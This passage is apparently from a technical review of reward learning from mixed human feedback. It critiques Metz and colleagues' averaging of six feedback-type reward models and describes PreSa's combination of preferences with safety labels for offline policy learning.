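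The simulated demonstrations and corrections came from an expert policy trained on the reward that the learner was supposed to discover. Such an expert is not available for most tasks where people need preference feedback.

### Noise and accuracy

Real annotators make mistakes, so Metz and colleagues also added random errors to each type of feedback. Reward models trained on descriptions were the most robust, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. This difference is the main reason the researchers expect that the types could complement each other.

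The size of the difference depends on how the errors are scaled. For ratings, a noise level of 0.1 means errors with a standard deviation of one point on the ten-point scale. For descriptions, it means a tenth of the range of cluster rewards, and for demonstrations, small changes to the recorded states and actions. If most segments fall into two or three of the ten rating intervals, a one-point error could hide the real differences between ratings, so the same noise level may harm ratings more than descriptions. Measuring how often people err with each type of feedback would give a fairer scale.

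Moderate noise sometimes improved the policy, particularly with corrections, even though it made the reward model less accurate. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors mostly affect pairs of similar quality, so the reward model learns mainly from pairs that clearly differ.

A reward model's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the resulting policy performed. In the humanoid task, policies came close to expert level although the learned rewards correlated only weakly with the true reward. In the task with a four-legged body, the correlation was high but the policies were mediocre. Testing each reward model on held-out segments is therefore not enough to decide which feedback types to combine.

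### Averaging six reward models

Metz and colleagues combined the six feedback types by training a separate reward model on each and averaging the models' predictions. A second version gave more weight to models with lower uncertainty, measured by the spread among several predictions from the same model. A model with a spread of 0.1 would count three times as much as one with a spread of 0.3.

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, the mixture matched the best single type and clearly beat the average of the single types. On Walker2d, another two-legged task, it performed at or below that average, even with the weighting by certainty.

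Even in the good result, the mixture had the advantage of more feedback. It used all six datasets, or 60,000 items, while each single-type policy used 10,000. If errors shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$, six times as many labels of one type would cut the error by 59%. The mixture only equalled the best single type, so a single-type baseline with 60,000 items might have beaten it.

Averaging is also a weak way to combine feedback types, because each model resolves its own ambiguities before the program combines the models. The earlier team example shows how badly this can fail. Agents 1 and 2 truly contribute 3 and 1 in trajectory X, and 1 each in trajectory Y.

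| Reward model | X | Y | Better trajectory | Better agent in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every trajectory-level answer | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | X (correct) | Agent 2 (wrong) |
| Fits every agent-versus-agent answer | 3, 1 | 11, 11 | Y (wrong) | Agent 1 (correct) |
| Average of the two | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | Y (wrong) | Tie (wrong) |
| One model fitted to both | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | X (correct) | Agent 1 (correct) |

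Each of the first two models is perfectly accurate on its own type of question, but averaging them gives the wrong answer to both questions. A single model fitted to all the answers would recover the true contributions, apart from a shared constant. This exact problem doesn't arise in Metz and colleagues' experiments, which have only one learner, but averaging still doesn't allow one type of feedback to correct what a model learned from another.

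Reward models trained on different feedback types also predict rewards on different scales. A rating of at most 10, spread over 50 steps, gives at most 0.2 per step, while a description gives the reward for a single step in the task's own units. Comparisons give it in units of the annotator's noise. Unless the program rescales the predictions, the model with the largest predictions dominates the average.

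Certainty is also an imperfect guide to which model to trust. The demonstration model learns to distinguish expert behaviour from random behaviour, which is easy. Its training data contains no mediocre behaviour, so its predictions about such behaviour could be consistent but wrong. Metz and colleagues mention poor calibration as a possible cause of the failures.

In preliminary experiments, selected combinations of feedback types worked better than all six together, which suggests that adding a weak type can make the combined result worse. But six types allow 57 combinations of two or more, and the best-scoring one would owe its score partly to luck, so only new runs could confirm its advantage.

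Simulation also hides conflicts between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found that the two sometimes favour opposite items when they come from people. A reward model trained on both could not fully match both types of feedback on those pairs, so the result would depend on how much weight the designer gave each type.

### Demonstrations followed by comparisons

Researchers have combined demonstrations with comparisons for longer than they have combined any other feedback types. Metz and colleagues cite Ibarz et al. (2018), who worked on Atari games, and Bıyık et al. (2022), who worked on robots. Both groups used demonstrations and comparisons in separate phases. Mehta and Losey (2022) instead trained one reward model on two or three types of feedback, including demonstrations and preferences.

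Collecting demonstrations and comparisons in separate phases fits the simulations by Jeon and colleagues and by Larian and colleagues, in which demonstrations were more informative than comparisons at first. Demonstrations can also help in a way that is largely independent of the reward model. If the policy starts by imitating a demonstration, annotators have good behaviour to compare from the beginning. This could help the policy escape a local optimum that more comparisons of its own behaviour would not reveal.

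If a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons beats comparisons alone, the demonstrations may have improved the reward model, the policy's exploration, or both. To isolate the effect on the reward model, an experiment could start both policies from the demonstrations, but fit one reward model to both types of feedback and the other to comparisons only. Metz and colleagues' study can't measure the effect on exploration, because its demonstrations affect the policy only through the reward model.

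### Preferences with safety labels

Combining feedback types has a clearer purpose when they measure different things. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026), annotators say which segment in each pair performed better and label each one safe or unsafe. A car that cuts in sharply to save time could be judged the better performer and still be labeled unsafe.

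An earlier method, Safe RLHF, fits one model to the reward and another to the cost of unsafe behaviour, then trains a policy on both. Gong and colleagues argue that errors in the two models compound over long tasks. Their method, PreSa, instead fits the policy directly to the labels. Like AMADPO, it works offline.

PreSa uses CPL's loss for the preferences. For safety, it scores each segment based on how likely the segment is under the policy compared with a reference policy, and a logistic function turns the score into the probability of a correct safety label. These probabilities must average at least $\delta$. If the score is the log of the likelihood ratio, $\delta = 0.8$ roughly requires safe segments to be four times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, and unsafe ones a quarter as likely.

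The program then solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\nu \ge 0}\; L_{\text{pref}}(\pi) + \nu\,\big(\delta - \bar p(\pi)\big),$$

where $\bar p(\pi)$ is the average probability of a correct safety label. While $\bar p$ is below $\delta$, the multiplier $\nu$ grows and safety counts for more. Once the policy meets the requirement, $\nu$ can shrink and preferences matter more again. AMADPO's designer has to fix the weight $\lambda$ between its two losses in advance, whereas PreSa's designer chooses a required level of safety and the program finds the weight.

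Gong and colleagues tested PreSa with program-generated labels on simulated robot and driving tasks, and with human feedback on driving tasks. With program-generated labels, it met the safety requirements and earned higher rewards than the other methods that learned from both types of feedback. Its policies were safe at least as often as those from offline methods with access to the true reward and cost. With human feedback, its policies completed more of the driving task and drove safely more often than those from Safe RLHF or from methods that used preferences alone.

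PreSa scored better on both safety and completion than a baseline trained on preferences alone. But each pair of segments comes with one preference and two safety labels, so PreSa had three labels for every one in the baseline. The safety result is unsurprising, because the preferences concern performance and the baseline could learn about safety only incidentally. The higher completion score is more interesting, and safety labels may have contributed to it by helping the policy avoid crashes that would have ended the drive early.

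A baseline that imitates only the safe segments comes close to testing the safety labels alone, although it uses a simpler learner. A test with equal budgets could have annotators give three preferences, with instructions to consider safety, instead of one preference and two safety labels. This would show whether separate safety labels are necessary or whether it is enough to have annotators consider safety in their preferences.
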